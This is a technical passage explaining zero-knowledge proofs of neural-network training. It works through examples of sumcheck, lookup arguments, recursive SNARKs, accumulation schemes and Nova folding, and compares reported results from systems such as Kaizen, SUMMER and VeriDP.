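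Image networks use convolutions, which slide a small filter across the image. Balbás and colleagues rewrite these as matrix products too. For a 3×3 image and a 2×2 filter, they copy the pixels under each of the filter's four positions into a row of a 4×4 matrix, then multiply that matrix by the list of four filter weights. In their protocol, the proof size and verification time don't depend on the size of the image.

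### The weight update and its remainder

Let the targets in the example be *Y* = [[18, 22], [43, 51]]. The error is *E* = *Z* − *Y* = [[1, 0], [0, −1]], and with half the squared error as the loss, the weight gradient is *G* = [[5, 7], [−6, −8]]. The update is *W*′ = *W* − *ηG*, so a learning rate *η* of ¼ would change the first weight from 1 to 1 − 5/4 = −0.25.

If the system stores only whole numbers, the prover has to round, and it proves the rounding with a remainder *R*:

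4*W*′ + *R* = 4*W* − *G*

Rounding down gives *W*′ = [[−1, 0], [4, 6]] and *R* = [[3, 1], [2, 0]]. Each remainder must be 0, 1, 2 or 3. Without that restriction, the developer could set the first weight to 100 and the first remainder to −401, and the equation would still hold.

The equation needs no sumcheck because it contains only additions and multiplications by constants. The extension of a sum is the sum of the extensions, so the verifier can check the equation at a single random point. At (2,3), *W*′ is 18, *R* is −5, *W* is 8 and *G* is −35, and both sides equal 67.

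Real systems use much finer fixed-point numbers. If the prover scales down by 2¹⁶ after multiplying, every weight has a 16-bit remainder. A network with 10 million weights then has 160 million remainder bits per iteration, unless the prover uses a lookup instead. Adam needs more remainder checks because it also divides and takes square roots.

### Activations, bits and lookups

The activation function ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others alone. No polynomial of low degree does this. According to *zkDL*, early systems for proving training replaced such functions with squares or other polynomials, which changes the network. *zkDL* proves the real ReLU by splitting each number into bits. With three bits worth 1, 2 and −4, for example, −3 is 1 + 0·2 − 4. The last bit is 1 exactly when the number is negative, so if *s* is that bit and *z* the rounded input, then

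activation = (1 − *s*) · *z*

gradient after ReLU = (1 − *s*) · gradient before it

where "after" and "before" follow the direction of the backward pass. Both equations must use the same committed *s*. Otherwise a developer could let a neuron take part in the forward pass and block its gradient. The prover must also show that each supposed bit *a* really is 0 or 1, which it does by proving *a*(*a* − 1) = 0. The bits that do not enter *z* form the rounding remainder, so one set of bits serves both purposes.

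Multiplying two matrices entry by entry requires a sumcheck, because multiplying two extensions raises the degree. The usual tool is a polynomial called eq. For single bits, eq(*x*, *y*) = *xy* + (1 − *x*)(1 − *y*), which is 1 if the bits are equal and 0 if they differ. For longer strings, eq is the product of one such factor per bit. The extension of an entry-by-entry product at a random point *u* is the sum, over all positions *i*, of eq(*u*, *i*) times the product of the two entries at position *i*.

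The bits the prover commits to can outnumber the layer's weights. A layer with 1,024 inputs and 1,024 outputs has about one million weights. With a batch of 64 and 32 bits for each value and each gradient, the prover commits to 4.2 million bits for the activations.

A lookup argument avoids the bits by showing that every value appears in a public table. For remainders from 0 to 3, the table is (0, 1, 2, 3). The prover commits to its values *s*ᵢ and to counts *m*ⱼ, which record how often each table entry *t*ⱼ occurs. The verifier picks a random *β*, and the prover shows that

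Σ 1/(*β* + *s*ᵢ) = Σ *m*ⱼ/(*β* + *t*ⱼ)

If the values are 1, 3 and 3, both sides equal 1/(*β* + 1) + 2/(*β* + 3). A value outside the table, such as 5, would add 1/(*β* + 5) on the left, and no choice of counts could match it except at a few values of *β*. Both sides are sums, so sumcheck can prove their values. For a function such as tanh, the table has a column of inputs and a column of outputs, and a random factor combines each pair into one number. The verifier has to build the table itself; otherwise the prover could choose a different activation function.

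In the version Liao and colleagues use, the prover also commits to the fractions 1/(*β* + *s*ᵢ). These are full-size field elements even when the *s*ᵢ are small, so a lookup replaces many tiny numbers with a few large ones.

Softmax, which turns a list of scores into probabilities, needs exponentials over a wide range. Liang and colleagues split the exponent into digits. For example, exp(−3.7) is exp(−3) · exp(−0.7), so two tables of ten entries can replace one of a hundred. Each score then needs one lookup per digit, and a language model with 32 attention heads and a 512-token input has 8.4 million scores in every layer. In their tests on models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, softmax took 56 to 64% of the proving time for a forward pass, while the weight matrices took 4 to 6 seconds of a total of 41 to 59. A training proof also has to cover the backward pass, and Liao and colleagues extend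 lookups to the gradients of softmax and of SwiGLU, an activation function common in language models.

### Following the claims to the end

As in GKR, the proof goes through the iteration backwards, starting from the update. For the one-layer example, after the prover has committed to *W*, *W*′, *R*, *X* and *Y*, it proceeds as follows:

1. The verifier picks the point (2,3). The prover states that *W*′(2,3) = 18, *W*(2,3) = 8 and *R*(2,3) = −5. The update equation then requires *G*(2,3) = −35.
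2. A sumcheck for *G* = *EX*ᵀ with the challenge 5 replaces this claim with *E*(2,5) = −6 and *X*(3,5) = 16.
3. Since *E* = *Z* − *Y*, the prover states that *Z*(2,5) = 122 and *Y*(2,5) = 128.
4. A sumcheck for *Z* = *WX* with the challenge 4 replaces the claim about *Z* with *W*(2,4) = 9 and *X*(4,5) = 18.

The remaining claims are all about committed values, and none are about *Z*, *E* or *G*, so the prover never has to commit to those three. Step 3 connects the errors to the labels. Sharma found that the verifier for linear regression lacked this connection.

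In a network with several layers, sumcheck reduces claims about the weight gradients to claims about the loss through the backward pass, then to claims about the training data through the forward pass. Each activation function adds claims about committed bits or lookup columns.

| Values | Where the claims come from | What settles them |
|---|---|---|
| Old weights | Forward product, input gradient, update | Commitment in the state before the iteration |
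| New weights | Update | Commitment in the state after it |
| Batch and labels | First layer, loss | Commitment to the dataset |
| Bits, remainders, lookup columns | Activations, rounding | Commitments for this iteration only |
| Layer outputs and gradients | Neighbouring operations | Further sumchecks and the committed bits |

Liang and colleagues explain how linking the sumchecks exposes false claims. The verifier checks that each sumcheck starts from exactly the point and value left over from the previous operation. If a claim is false, the prover has to make another false claim unless a random challenge happens to hide the error, and this continues until a claim contradicts a commitment or public data. Their forward passes take between 1,166 and 1,926 sumchecks, and the combined chance that a challenge hides an error is below 2⁻²⁰⁹. The commitments are easier to attack and limit the security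 of the whole proof to about 127 bits.

*zkDL* also commits to the weight gradients, although the chain above does not require this. Because the inputs and outputs of every operation are then fixed, the prover can handle layers in any order and batch them, even across iterations.

### Merging claims about the same polynomial

The example ends with two claims about the old weights, *W*(2,3) = 8 and *W*(2,4) = 9. Proving each one separately against the commitment would be wasteful, and in a long chain the number of claims can grow exponentially. In basic GKR, each claim about a layer leaves two claims about the layer before it, so if the prover followed them all separately, 20 layers would produce about a million claims.

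Balbás and colleagues describe a way to merge any number of claims about one polynomial. The verifier picks a random number, say 10, and the prover has to justify 8 + 10 · 9 = 98. Each value of *W* is a weighted sum of its entries, with eq supplying the weights, so the combined claim is also a sum over the entries:

98 = Σ [eq((2,3), *y*) + 10 · eq((2,4), *y*)] · *W*(*y*)

For the four entries, the bracket equals 32, −43, −64 and 86. Multiplying these by 1, 2, 3 and 4 and adding gives 98. A sumcheck with the challenges 6 and 7 then leaves a single claim, *W*(6,7) = 20. The verifier can compute the bracket at that point by itself because eq is a public formula. If one of the original claims had been false, the combined claim would be false too, unless the random number cancelled the error.

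For 10 million weights, merging three claims takes 24 rounds and 76 field elements, about 2.4 kilobytes. The prover's work grows with the number of weights times the number of claims. Li and Fan's proofs cover recurrent networks, which reuse the same weights at every position in a text, so a single iteration can leave many claims about one matrix.

Old weights, new weights and data are different polynomials, so this method alone cannot merge them. But the prover can pad them to the same size and merge the claims about each one in parallel, using the same challenges, so that they all end at the same point. With the Pedersen commitments in *zkDL*, multiplying the commitments to two lists gives a commitment to the sum of the lists, so the verifier can combine several commitments with random factors and check one evaluation for all of them.

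The remaining claim must not reveal the weights. The equation *W*(6,7) = 20 involves four private numbers, and four such equations can be enough to solve for all of them. In the protocol of Liang and colleagues, the prover therefore blinds the commitments with random numbers and proves evaluations without sending the underlying lists. It also masks the round polynomials, which requires one extra committed polynomial per sumcheck.

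### What the proof costs

ChainSafe's *Understanding GKR*, citing Thaler's 2013 paper, says that for matrix multiplication alone, the prover is less than ten times slower than a C++ program that simply evaluates the circuit. *Scalable zkSNARKs for Matrix Computations* (Cong, Chow and colleagues, 2025) extends efficient proving to whole networks. For *M* operations on *n* × *n* matrices, its prover's time grows with *Mn*², whereas ordinary multiplication takes *Mn*³ steps.

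Generating a proof still takes thousands of times as long as doing the computation on a GPU. *zkDL* takes just under a second to prove one update of an eight-layer network with 10 million weights and a batch of 64. If the layers are fully connected, the three products take about six operations per weight per example, or 3.8 billion operations. A GPU that performs ten trillion operations per second needs 0.4 milliseconds for that, so the proof takes roughly 2,600 times as long. For the 1.3-billion-weight model that Liang and colleagues tested, a forward pass over 512 tokens takes about 1.3 trillion operations. The A100 they used could do this in about 4 milliseconds at its peak of 312 trillion operations per second. The proof took 59 seconds, about 14,000 times as long. GPUs rarely reach their peak, so the real ratio is somewhat lower.

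*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) cites a much higher estimate for training, about 500,000 times. It treats this as a limit of current methods and proposes proving randomly chosen parts of a run instead. It also objects that existing proofs check fixed-point arithmetic, while GPUs train in floating point. Newer work such as *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (2026) may help to reduce this mismatch.

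Much of the gap comes from the size of the numbers. GPUs have special hardware for multiplying 16-bit numbers, while many proof systems calculate with numbers of about 256 bits, and commitments also require elliptic-curve operations. Liang and colleagues needed 175 seconds to commit to the weights of the 1.3-billion-weight model, three times as long as they took to prove the forward pass. In their audit the developer does this once, but a developer who trains all the weights has to commit to new ones after every iteration. If the developer trains only a small add-on, most of the weights stay fixed and their commitment can be reused. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put the proving time of Liao and colleagues' system at about 250 seconds per iteration for a model with 13 billion weights.

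Checking a proof takes far less computation than producing one. Sharma's proofs for small regression models are up to about 80 kilobytes per iteration and take about half a second each to check, and this time grows with the number of columns in the data. Checking 100,000 iterations would take about 14 hours. To spare the outside verifier this work, a joining method has to process the leftover claims from every iteration.

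## Joining step proofs by checking each inside the next

In the oldest joining method, each step's proof also proves that the previous step's proof passes verification, so an outsider only has to check the last one. The security-audit company Veridise calls the result a recursive SNARK in its introduction, *Recursive SNARKs and incrementally verifiable computation (IVC)*. The method works with any SNARK whose verifier fits into a circuit. The slowdown for the developer depends on the size of that circuit, which in sumcheck-based proofs comes mostly from the polynomial commitments.

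### What each proof states

The verifier *V* of a SNARK is a program, so the developer can build a larger step function *F*′ that contains both *F* and *V*. It takes the step number *i*, the states *z*₀ and *z*ᵢ, the private input *ω*ᵢ and the previous proof Πᵢ, and it checks

- if *i* = 0, that *z*ᵢ = *z*₀
- if *i* > 0, that *V* accepts Πᵢ as a proof that *i* steps lead from *z*₀ to *z*ᵢ
- in both cases, that *z*ᵢ₊₁ = *F*(*z*ᵢ, *ω*ᵢ)

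The new proof Πᵢ₊₁ is an ordinary SNARK for *F*′. Its public part consists of *i* + 1, *z*₀ and *z*ᵢ₊₁, and everything else is witness. For the one-weight model, which went from 0 to 2, 4 and 3.5, the three proofs are:

| Proof | Public claim | What the circuit checks |
|---|---|---|
| Π₁ | One iteration leads from 0 to 2 | The starting weight is 0, and the formula turns 0 into 2 |
| Π₂ | Two iterations lead from 0 to 4 | *V* accepts Π₁, and the formula turns 2 into 4 |
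| Π₃ | Three iterations lead from 0 to 3.5 | *V* accepts Π₂, and the formula turns 4 into 3.5 |

In the base case, *i* = 0, there is no earlier proof to check. The circuit is the same in every step, so it still contains the equations for *V*. The developer fills them with dummy values, and the circuit ignores the result. In VeriDP, by Abdolmaleki and colleagues, the developer instead starts by making a separate proof Π₀ that it knows the initial weights behind the published commitment, and that these weights have the declared dimensions and lie within the declared bounds.

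Suppose the developer wants to replace the weight 4 with a stolen weight of 9 after the second iteration. It would need a proof that two iterations lead from 0 to 9, which is infeasible to make if the SNARK is sound. It could instead set *i* to 0 and use the base case again, which requires no earlier proof. But it would then be publicly claiming one iteration starting from 9, and an outsider who expects three iterations starting from 0 would reject the proof.

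The verifier also needs a verification key, which the developer computes from the circuit. The circuit can't contain its own key, because adding the key would change the circuit and therefore the key. A common solution is to include a hash of the key in the public claim. Each step checks the previous proof with the key that matches that hash and puts the same hash in its own claim. The outsider then compares the hash with that of the correct key. If the circuit accepted any key, the developer could make Π₁ with a circuit that checks nothing, then use the correct circuit for the later steps.

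### A circuit that contains its own verifier

Proving time grows at least in proportion to the number of equations. If *F* has a million equations and *V* has 20,000, recursion adds 2% to the proving time of each step. If *V* instead has 10 million, each step takes eleven times as long as proving *F* alone.

The size of *V* in turn depends on the size of the circuit it checks, and that circuit includes *V*. If *F*′ has *N* equations and checking a proof about *N* equations takes *v*(*N*) equations, then

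*N* = |*F*| + *v*(*N*)

where |*F*| is the size of *F*. The table compares two invented verifiers, one that grows with the logarithm of *N* and one that grows with its square root.

| Size of *F* | *v*(*N*) = 10,000 · log₂*N* | *v*(*N*) = 2,000 · √*N* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 202,000 equations, 17% of the circuit | 4.8 million, 83% |
| 100 million | 266,000 equations, 0.3% of the circuit | 22 million, 18% |

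Recursion in this form needs a SNARK with fast verification, because no circuit could contain its own verifier if checking a proof took at least one equation for every equation in the circuit. A single training iteration of a real network is a very large *F*, so even a fairly slow verifier takes up only a modest share of the circuit. But a general-purpose SNARK also requires writing out that large *F* as equations, which sumcheck exists largely to avoid.

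### What the verifier of a sumcheck proof does

Checking the product of two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns takes 12 rounds of sumcheck. In each round the prover sends a polynomial *p*(*b*) = *k*₀ + *k*₁*b* + *k*₂*b*². The verifier checks that *p*(0) + *p*(1), which is 2*k*₀ + *k*₁ + *k*₂, equals the current claim. In R1CS this takes one equation, since additions don't need equations of their own. The verifier then computes *p*(*r*) at the challenge *r* as *k*₀ + *r*(*k*₁ + *r·k*₂), which takes two more equations. All 12 rounds need 36 equations.

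The challenges take far more equations. With Fiat-Shamir, the verifier must recompute each challenge by hashing the prover's messages, and in recursion it does this inside the circuit. A Poseidon hash takes about 250 equations, so the 12 challenges, with one hash per round, take about 3,000. A conventional hash such as SHA-256 works on individual bits and takes tens of thousands of equations each time. Putting the hash inside the circuit is also a security risk, because researchers have found attacks on Fiat-Shamir for GKR proofs about circuits that can compute the hash.

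These parts are still manageable for a large network. Liang and colleagues needed 1,166 to 1,926 sumchecks for a forward pass of their language models. If each had 12 rounds, checking the rounds and recomputing the challenges would take 3.5 to 5.8 million equations. At Nova's rate of one microsecond per equation, that would add about 4 to 6 seconds of proving, compared with 41 to 59 seconds for their forward-pass proofs. The prover can also run several sumchecks in parallel and reuse the same challenges, which reduces the number of hashes.

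In GKR for general circuits, the verifier also has to use the circuit's wiring, meaning which gates add, which multiply, and where their inputs come from. At the end of each layer's sumcheck, it receives two values from the layer before and combines them according to that wiring. Abdolmaleki and colleagues write the wiring as two polynomials, one for addition gates and one for multiplication gates, which the verifier evaluates at random points. For an irregular circuit, this can take as long as reading the whole circuit. Neural networks have regular wiring that short formulas can describe, and the sumcheck for matrix products doesn't need wiring polynomials.

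That leaves the openings, the proofs that a committed polynomial has the claimed value at the claimed point. Many commitment schemes use elliptic curves, whose points can be added together and multiplied by whole numbers. Multiplying a point by a 256-bit number takes 256 rounds, each of which doubles a point and, if the next bit is 1, adds another point to it. A circuit can't skip the addition when the bit is 0, so it always computes the sum and then chooses whether to keep it. Doubling takes four equations, addition three and the choice two, so one multiplication needs 256 · 9 = 2,304 equations, leaving aside special cases.

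That count assumes the circuit works in the same field as the points' coordinates. Usually it works in the field of the committed numbers, which is different. The circuit then has to simulate arithmetic in the coordinate field, for example by splitting each number into four 64-bit pieces. One multiplication becomes 16 smaller ones, plus checks that every piece is in range. Many recursive systems avoid this by alternating between two curves, where each curve's coordinates lie in the field of the other's committed numbers.

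A polynomial with 2²⁴ entries, about 16.8 million, is large enough for a network with 10 million weights. In an opening of the type used by Halo, a 2019 proof system, the prover sends two points in each of 24 rounds, and the verifier multiplies each point by a number derived from the challenges. The verifier must then combine all 16.8 million points of the commitment key. The table compares this with the 12-round sumcheck.

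| Part of the check | Work in the circuit | Equations |
|---|---|---|
| Sumcheck rounds | One comparison and two multiplications per round | 36 |
| Sumcheck challenges | 12 Poseidon hashes | 3,000 |
| Rounds of the opening | 48 point multiplications | 110,000 |
| End of the opening | 16.8 million point multiplications | 38.7 billion |

At Nova's rate, proving the last line alone would take almost 11 hours for each opening.

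Other commitment schemes avoid that line, but their own checks take many equations. Sharma uses multilinear KZG commitments, whose verifier computes pairings, which are operations on two curve points that let it check products of hidden numbers. A polynomial of this size needs about 24 pairings, and each takes many more equations than a point multiplication. Commitments built only from hashes need no curves, but their verifier checks random positions against a Merkle tree. With 24 levels, checking 100 positions takes 2,400 hashes, or 600,000 equations.

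### Postponing the expensive check

An accumulation scheme leaves the check that takes the most computation out of the circuit. The developer carries a pending claim, called the accumulator, from step to step. In each step the circuit merges the new claim into it, and someone checks the accumulator once, after the last step. *KZH-Fold* (Kadianakis, Zapico and colleagues) credits Halo with the first accumulation scheme.

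The method depends on a pattern in those 16.8 million multiplications. The commitment key is a public list of curve points, one for each entry of the polynomial. With four points *G*₀ to *G*₃ and the challenge 2, the first round of an opening replaces the list with *G*₀ + 2*G*₁ and *G*₂ + 2*G*₃. With the challenge 3, the second round combines these two into

*Q* = *G*₀ + 2*G*₁ + 3*G*₂ + 6*G*₃

So *Q* is a commitment to the list (1, 2, 3, 6), the coefficients of (1 + 2*X*)(1 + 3*X*²). For 16.8 million points, the polynomial has 24 such factors. Computing *Q* takes millions of point multiplications, while evaluating the polynomial at one value of *X* takes only a few dozen ordinary multiplications.

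The prover therefore sends *Q*, and the circuit records the claim "*Q* is a commitment to (1 + 2*X*)(1 + 3*X*²)" without checking it. Suppose the next step uses the challenges 5 and 4 and leaves the claim that *Q*′ is a commitment to (1 + 5*X*)(1 + 4*X*²). To merge the two claims, the circuit derives a random factor, say 10, and a random point, say *X* = 2. At that point, the polynomials equal 65 and 187, so *Q* + 10*Q*′ must commit to a polynomial that equals 65 + 1,870 = 1,935. The prover shows this with another opening, and the circuit checks only its rounds. That opening ends with one new unchecked point, which replaces both *Q* and *Q*′.

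If *Q* is wrong, the combined point almost certainly commits to a polynomial with a different value at *X* = 2. Then either the opening fails or the new pending claim is also false. A false claim can pass from step to step this way until the final check exposes it, so an outsider who skips that check has no evidence about any of the steps, however many proofs the circuits have accepted.

The final check in Halo still takes 16.8 million point multiplications for a polynomial of this size, but it happens only once for the whole run and outside any circuit. At the speed of Nova's code for 64-bit numbers, it would take about 1.7 seconds, though full-size numbers take longer.

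Kadianakis and colleagues propose a scheme with a different balance. Merging a claim takes three point multiplications, and both the accumulator and the final check grow with the square root of the polynomial's size. For 2²⁴ entries:

| Scheme | Point multiplications per merge | Accumulator | Final check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halo | At least 48 | Under 1 kilobyte | 16.8 million point multiplications |
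| KZH-fold | 3 | About 800 kilobytes | About 4,096 pairings |

KZH-fold requires a trusted setup, in which participants create the public parameters from secret random numbers and then delete those numbers. Anyone who kept all the secrets could forge proofs. Nova postpones the entire check of a step, so its circuit needs only two point multiplications, but its accumulator is as large as the step itself. In tests with 2,000 Poseidon hashes, KZH-fold had an accumulator 2,000 times smaller than Nova's and a final check 50 times faster, but its prover took three times as long. A single developer can keep a large accumulator on its own machine. The size becomes a problem if several organizations take turns training a model, because each one has to download the accumulator and run the final check before it can safely continue.

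Accumulation also helps within a single pass through a network. *ZKTorch* (2025) translates models into basic operations and proves each operation with a protocol made for it. The many small proofs would together be large, so the system merges them with an accumulation scheme called Mira. ZKTorch covers every model in version 4.1 of MLPerf Edge Inference, a standard benchmark suite for running trained models on small devices. A training iteration has the same mix of operations, plus a backward pass for each.

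### Kaizen

*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* describes Kaizen, which proves each training iteration with a sumcheck-based protocol in the style of GKR and then composes the proofs recursively. General-purpose recursion would have to express both the training arithmetic and the checks on commitment openings as equations. Kaizen's framework is designed for GKR-style proofs and uses aggregatable polynomial commitments, which let the prover merge openings from different iterations.

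Pedersen commitments, though not necessarily the type Kaizen uses, show how such merging can work. The one-layer example began with the weights 1, 2, 3 and 4 and ended with −1, 0, 4 and 6. Their polynomials are

*W*(*x*, *y*) = 1 + 2*x* + *y*

*W*′(*x*, *y*) = −1 + 5*x* + *y* + *xy*

Suppose the running claim from earlier iterations is *W*(6,7) = 20, and the latest iteration adds *W*′(6,7) = 78. The circuit picks a random factor, say 10, and combines the two commitments with one point multiplication and one addition. This gives a commitment to the list (−9, 2, 43, 64), whose first entry is 1 + 10 · (−1) = −9. The circuit also computes 20 + 10 · 78 = 800. The new running claim is that the polynomial for the combined list equals 800 at (6,7), which is true because −9 + 52 · 6 + 11 · 7 + 10 · 42 = 800.

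If the developer had claimed 79 instead of 78, the running claim would be 810, which is false for the combined list. Two false claims can cancel out for at most one value of the random factor. Claims from different iterations normally concern different points, so the prover first moves them to a common point with a 24-round sumcheck, whose hashes add about 6,000 equations. The developer has to keep the combined list of 10 million entries and update it in each iteration. To publish a proof, it proves one opening.

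Abbaszadeh and colleagues tested Kaizen on VGG-11, an image-recognition network, with 10 million weights and a batch of 16. The prover took 22 minutes per iteration. The proof was 1.36 megabytes and took 103 milliseconds to check, however many iterations it covered. They report that Kaizen is 43 times faster than generic recursive proofs and needs at least 224 times less memory. By that figure, generic recursion would take almost 16 hours per iteration. The abstract gives no further detail about the baseline and does not name the hardware. The factor of 43 probably combines a faster proof of the training arithmetic with a smaller verifier circuit, so we can't tell from it how much the new recursion alone contributes.

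Alluri (2024), in *AI Auditing with ZK*, a set of talk slides, gives results for three networks, all with a batch of 16:

| Network | Prover time per iteration | Verifier time | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 193 seconds | 73 milliseconds | 1,021 kilobytes |
| AlexNet | 474 seconds | 86 milliseconds | 1,255 kilobytes |
| VGG-11 | 882 seconds | 130 milliseconds | 1,627 kilobytes |

The VGG-11 row shows a faster prover than the February 2024 abstract, but a larger proof and slower verification. The slides may draw on a later version of the system. They also show that proof size varies by network. From LeNet to VGG-11, prover time rises by a factor of 4.6, verifier time by 1.8 and proof size by 1.6. The number of iterations does not affect proof size.

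A proof of more than a megabyte is large for a SNARK. Alluri also lists ZKAudit, which proves single training iterations with a general-purpose system. For the image network MobileNet, its proof is about 9 kilobytes and takes 10 milliseconds to check. But a training run has thousands of iterations, and each needs its own proof. Eleven ZKAudit proofs take longer to check than one Kaizen proof, and about 150 take more space. To get a smaller proof from Kaizen, the developer can wrap the last recursive proof in a different SNARK with shorter proofs. Veridise describes this combination of a fast inner prover and a compact outer proof. The developer would have to write Kaizen's full verifier as a circuit for the outer SNARK, but would prove that circuit only once.

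### SUMMER

Li and Fan extend recursive proofs of training to recurrent networks, which read a text one position at a time and carry a hidden state forward. A one-weight version computes

*h*ₜ = *w* · *h*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ

With *w* = 2, *h*₀ = 0 and every input equal to 1, the hidden states are 1, 3 and 7. The last state is *w*² + *w* + 1, so its gradient with respect to *w* is 2*w* + 1 = 5. Training computes this gradient by going backwards through the positions. The third position contributes the hidden state it received, which is 3, and the second contributes 2 · 1 = 2. A proof has to show that the backward pass used the same hidden states as the forward pass, that all positions shared one weight, and that their contributions were added correctly.

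SUMMER proves these sums with sumcheck and uses lookup arguments for tanh and softmax. According to Alluri, Kaizen instead splits numbers into bits for its non-linear layers. SUMMER combines the iterations with Merkle trees, but a Merkle root shows only which proofs the developer stored, not whether they are valid. The final proof must also establish their validity, so SUMMER still needs recursive composition of its sumcheck and lookup proofs.

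Checking each proof inside the next forms a chain, so the proof for iteration 8 has to wait for the one for iteration 7. A tree can instead join the proofs for iterations 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on at the same time, then join the pairs, as in Valiant's plan for merging proofs. Each join has to check that the first half ends in the state where the second half begins. For 100,000 iterations, the tree has 17 levels. It needs about as many joins as a chain, but many machines can share them.

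For a character-level recurrent network with 12 million weights, SUMMER's prover took 70.1 seconds per iteration. The proof was 165 kilobytes and took 20 milliseconds to check. Li and Fan report that the prover was 8.5 times faster and 11.6 times more memory-efficient than their IVC baseline.

### What VeriDP measured

Abdolmaleki and colleagues use recursion for differentially private training. In their main application, several clients train copies of a shared model on their own data. Each client runs a fixed number of iterations and sends back the new weights with one recursive proof. The coordinator checks the proof before adding the weights to the shared model, so it excludes weights from any client that left out the noise needed for privacy.

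They argue that a single circuit for the whole run, as in the earlier system Confidential-DPproof, could miss violations in individual iterations. That doesn't follow if the circuit checks every iteration, because a single violation makes the whole statement false.

VeriDP reports proofs of 3 to 4 kilobytes that take 2 to 5 milliseconds to verify. The largest test used ResNet-18, an image network with 11.2 million weights. Proving 20 batches took 5,163 seconds, or 258 seconds per batch, and used at most 4.3 gigabytes of memory. The program ran on one core of an Intel i7-12650H processor in a machine with 64 gigabytes of memory.

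The protocol requires a proof that each gradient is correct. According to the evaluation, however, the program generates four proofs per batch, for clipping (limiting the size of each example's gradient), averaging, adding noise and updating the weights. None covers the forward and backward passes, and the paper doesn't list a separate proof for them. It counts their time under "others", together with Merkle proofs and logging. In Kaizen and SUMMER, these passes are a central part of what the prover has to prove.

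The paper also states that the program implements IVC to combine the batch proofs, but it doesn't time the recursion separately. Results for a smaller network with 422,000 weights give some indirect evidence: one batch took 11.4 seconds, and 500 batches took 5,257 seconds, or 10.5 seconds each. A single batch has no earlier proof to check, so a large verifier circuit should make longer runs slower per batch, but the 500-batch run took 8% less time per batch. Either joining the proofs takes very little time or the timings leave it out.

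The proof sizes are also hard to explain. According to the paper, opening proofs for its polynomial commitments grow with the square root of the polynomial's size. For 11.2 million weights, the square root is about 3,300, and that many curve points take up roughly 100 kilobytes. Yet the proofs for single batches average only 4.13 kilobytes for ResNet-18 and 3.2 kilobytes for a network 110 times smaller. Recursion can't explain the small size, because these proofs are from before any joining.

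Verification sometimes takes longer than the headline range, reaching 30 milliseconds in the ResNet-18 test with 100 batches. The smaller network took 8.8 milliseconds for 100 batches but only 2.7 for 200, so the variation looks like measurement noise rather than growth with the length of the run.

### Why the results do not form a ranking

| | Kaizen | SUMMER | VeriDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | VGG-11, 10 million weights | Recurrent network, 12 million | ResNet-18, 11.2 million |
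| Prover time per iteration | 22 minutes | 70.1 seconds | 258 seconds |
| Proof size | 1.36 megabytes | 165 kilobytes | About 4 kilobytes |
| Verifier time | 103 milliseconds | 20 milliseconds | 4 to 30 milliseconds |
| Measured statement | Gradient-descent iteration | Forward pass, backward pass and update | Clipping, averaging, noise and update |

The number of weights is a poor measure of the amount of computation, so SUMMER is not necessarily 19 times faster than Kaizen, even though their networks are similar in size. VGG-11 applies each filter weight at many places in an image, and a recurrent network applies each weight at every position in a text. The work per iteration therefore depends on the image size or text length, and on the batch size. Judging by its times per example, VeriDP uses batches of 32 examples, while Kaizen uses 16.

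The machines and security settings may differ as well. VeriDP ran on one core of a laptop processor, and the abstracts for Kaizen and SUMMER don't specify hardware. VeriDP's paper reports using a 255-bit field in its experiments, but its software section lists a 61-bit field as the default and a larger one as an option for higher security. Arithmetic in a 61-bit field is much faster because each number fits in one 64-bit machine word.

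The speedups also can't show which system has the better recursion, because their baselines are too far apart. Kaizen's factor of 43 implies a baseline of almost 16 hours per iteration, while SUMMER's factor of 8.5 implies one of about 10 minutes. In a fair test, both systems would prove training of the same network with the same batch, on the same machine and at the same security level, and the verifier circuit would be timed separately from the training arithmetic.

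## Folding one step into the next with Nova

With recursive proofs, the developer makes a proof in every step, even with accumulation. With Nova, by Kothapalli and colleagues, the developer instead merges the equations of each step into a running instance and makes a single proof at the end.

### Why adding two statements fails

The matrices *A*, *B* and *C* are the same in every step, and only the list of values *Z* changes. If *Z*₁ and *Z*₂ both satisfy the equations, the developer could try to pick a random *r* and keep only *Z*₁ + *r·Z*₂. A single equation, *a·b* = *c*, is enough to show what happens. The values (2, 3, 6) satisfy it, and so do (4, 5, 20). With *r* = 7 the sums are

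*a* = 2 + 7 · 4 = 30

*b* = 3 + 7 · 5 = 38

*c* = 6 + 7 · 20 = 146

But 30 · 38 is 1,140, which is nowhere near 146. Multiplying out for a general *r* shows why:

(2 + 4*r*)(3 + 5*r*) = 6 + 22*r* + 20*r*²

while *c* is only 6 + 20*r*. The 22*r* comes from multiplying values of one statement by values of the other. The 20 has the factor *r*² on the left but *r* on the right. There is also a problem that this small equation doesn't show. Every list *Z* contains the constant 1, and in the sum that entry becomes 1 + *r*, so any equation that uses the constant goes wrong.

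### The relaxed equation

Kothapalli and colleagues loosen the equation by adding two terms, a number *u* (unrelated to the prediction *u* in the one-weight model) and an error *E*:

*a·b* = *u·c* + *E*

An ordinary equation is the special case with *u* = 1 and *E* = 0. To fold two relaxed equations, the prover adds *a*, *b*, *c* and *u* with the factor *r* as before. The left side is then

*a*₁*b*₁ + *r*(*a*₁*b*₂ + *a*₂*b*₁) + *r*²*a*₂*b*₂

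and *u·c* is

*u*₁*c*₁ + *r*(*u*₁*c*₂ + *u*₂*c*₁) + *r*²*u*₂*c*₂

The new error has to be the difference between the two. The terms without *r* differ by *E*₁, because the first equation holds, and the *r*² terms differ by *E*₂, because the second one does. The difference between the middle terms is the cross term:

*T* = *a*₁*b*₂ + *a*₂*b*₁ − *u*₁*c*₂ − *u*₂*c*₁

The new error is therefore *E* = *E*₁ + *r·T* + *r*²*E*₂. In the example, *T* = 10 + 12 − 20 − 6 = −4. With *r* = 7, this gives *u* = 8 and *E* = −28, so the right side is 8 · 146 − 28 = 1,140, which now equals the left side.

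The result is again a relaxed equation, so the prover can fold another statement into it. For (1, 3, 3), the cross term is 30 · 3 + 1 · 38 − 8 · 3 − 146 = −42. With *r* = 2, the running values become *a* = 32, *b* = 44, *c* = 152, *u* = 10 and *E* = −112, and both sides equal 1,408. The prover still keeps only five numbers, and in a finite field they wrap around instead of growing.

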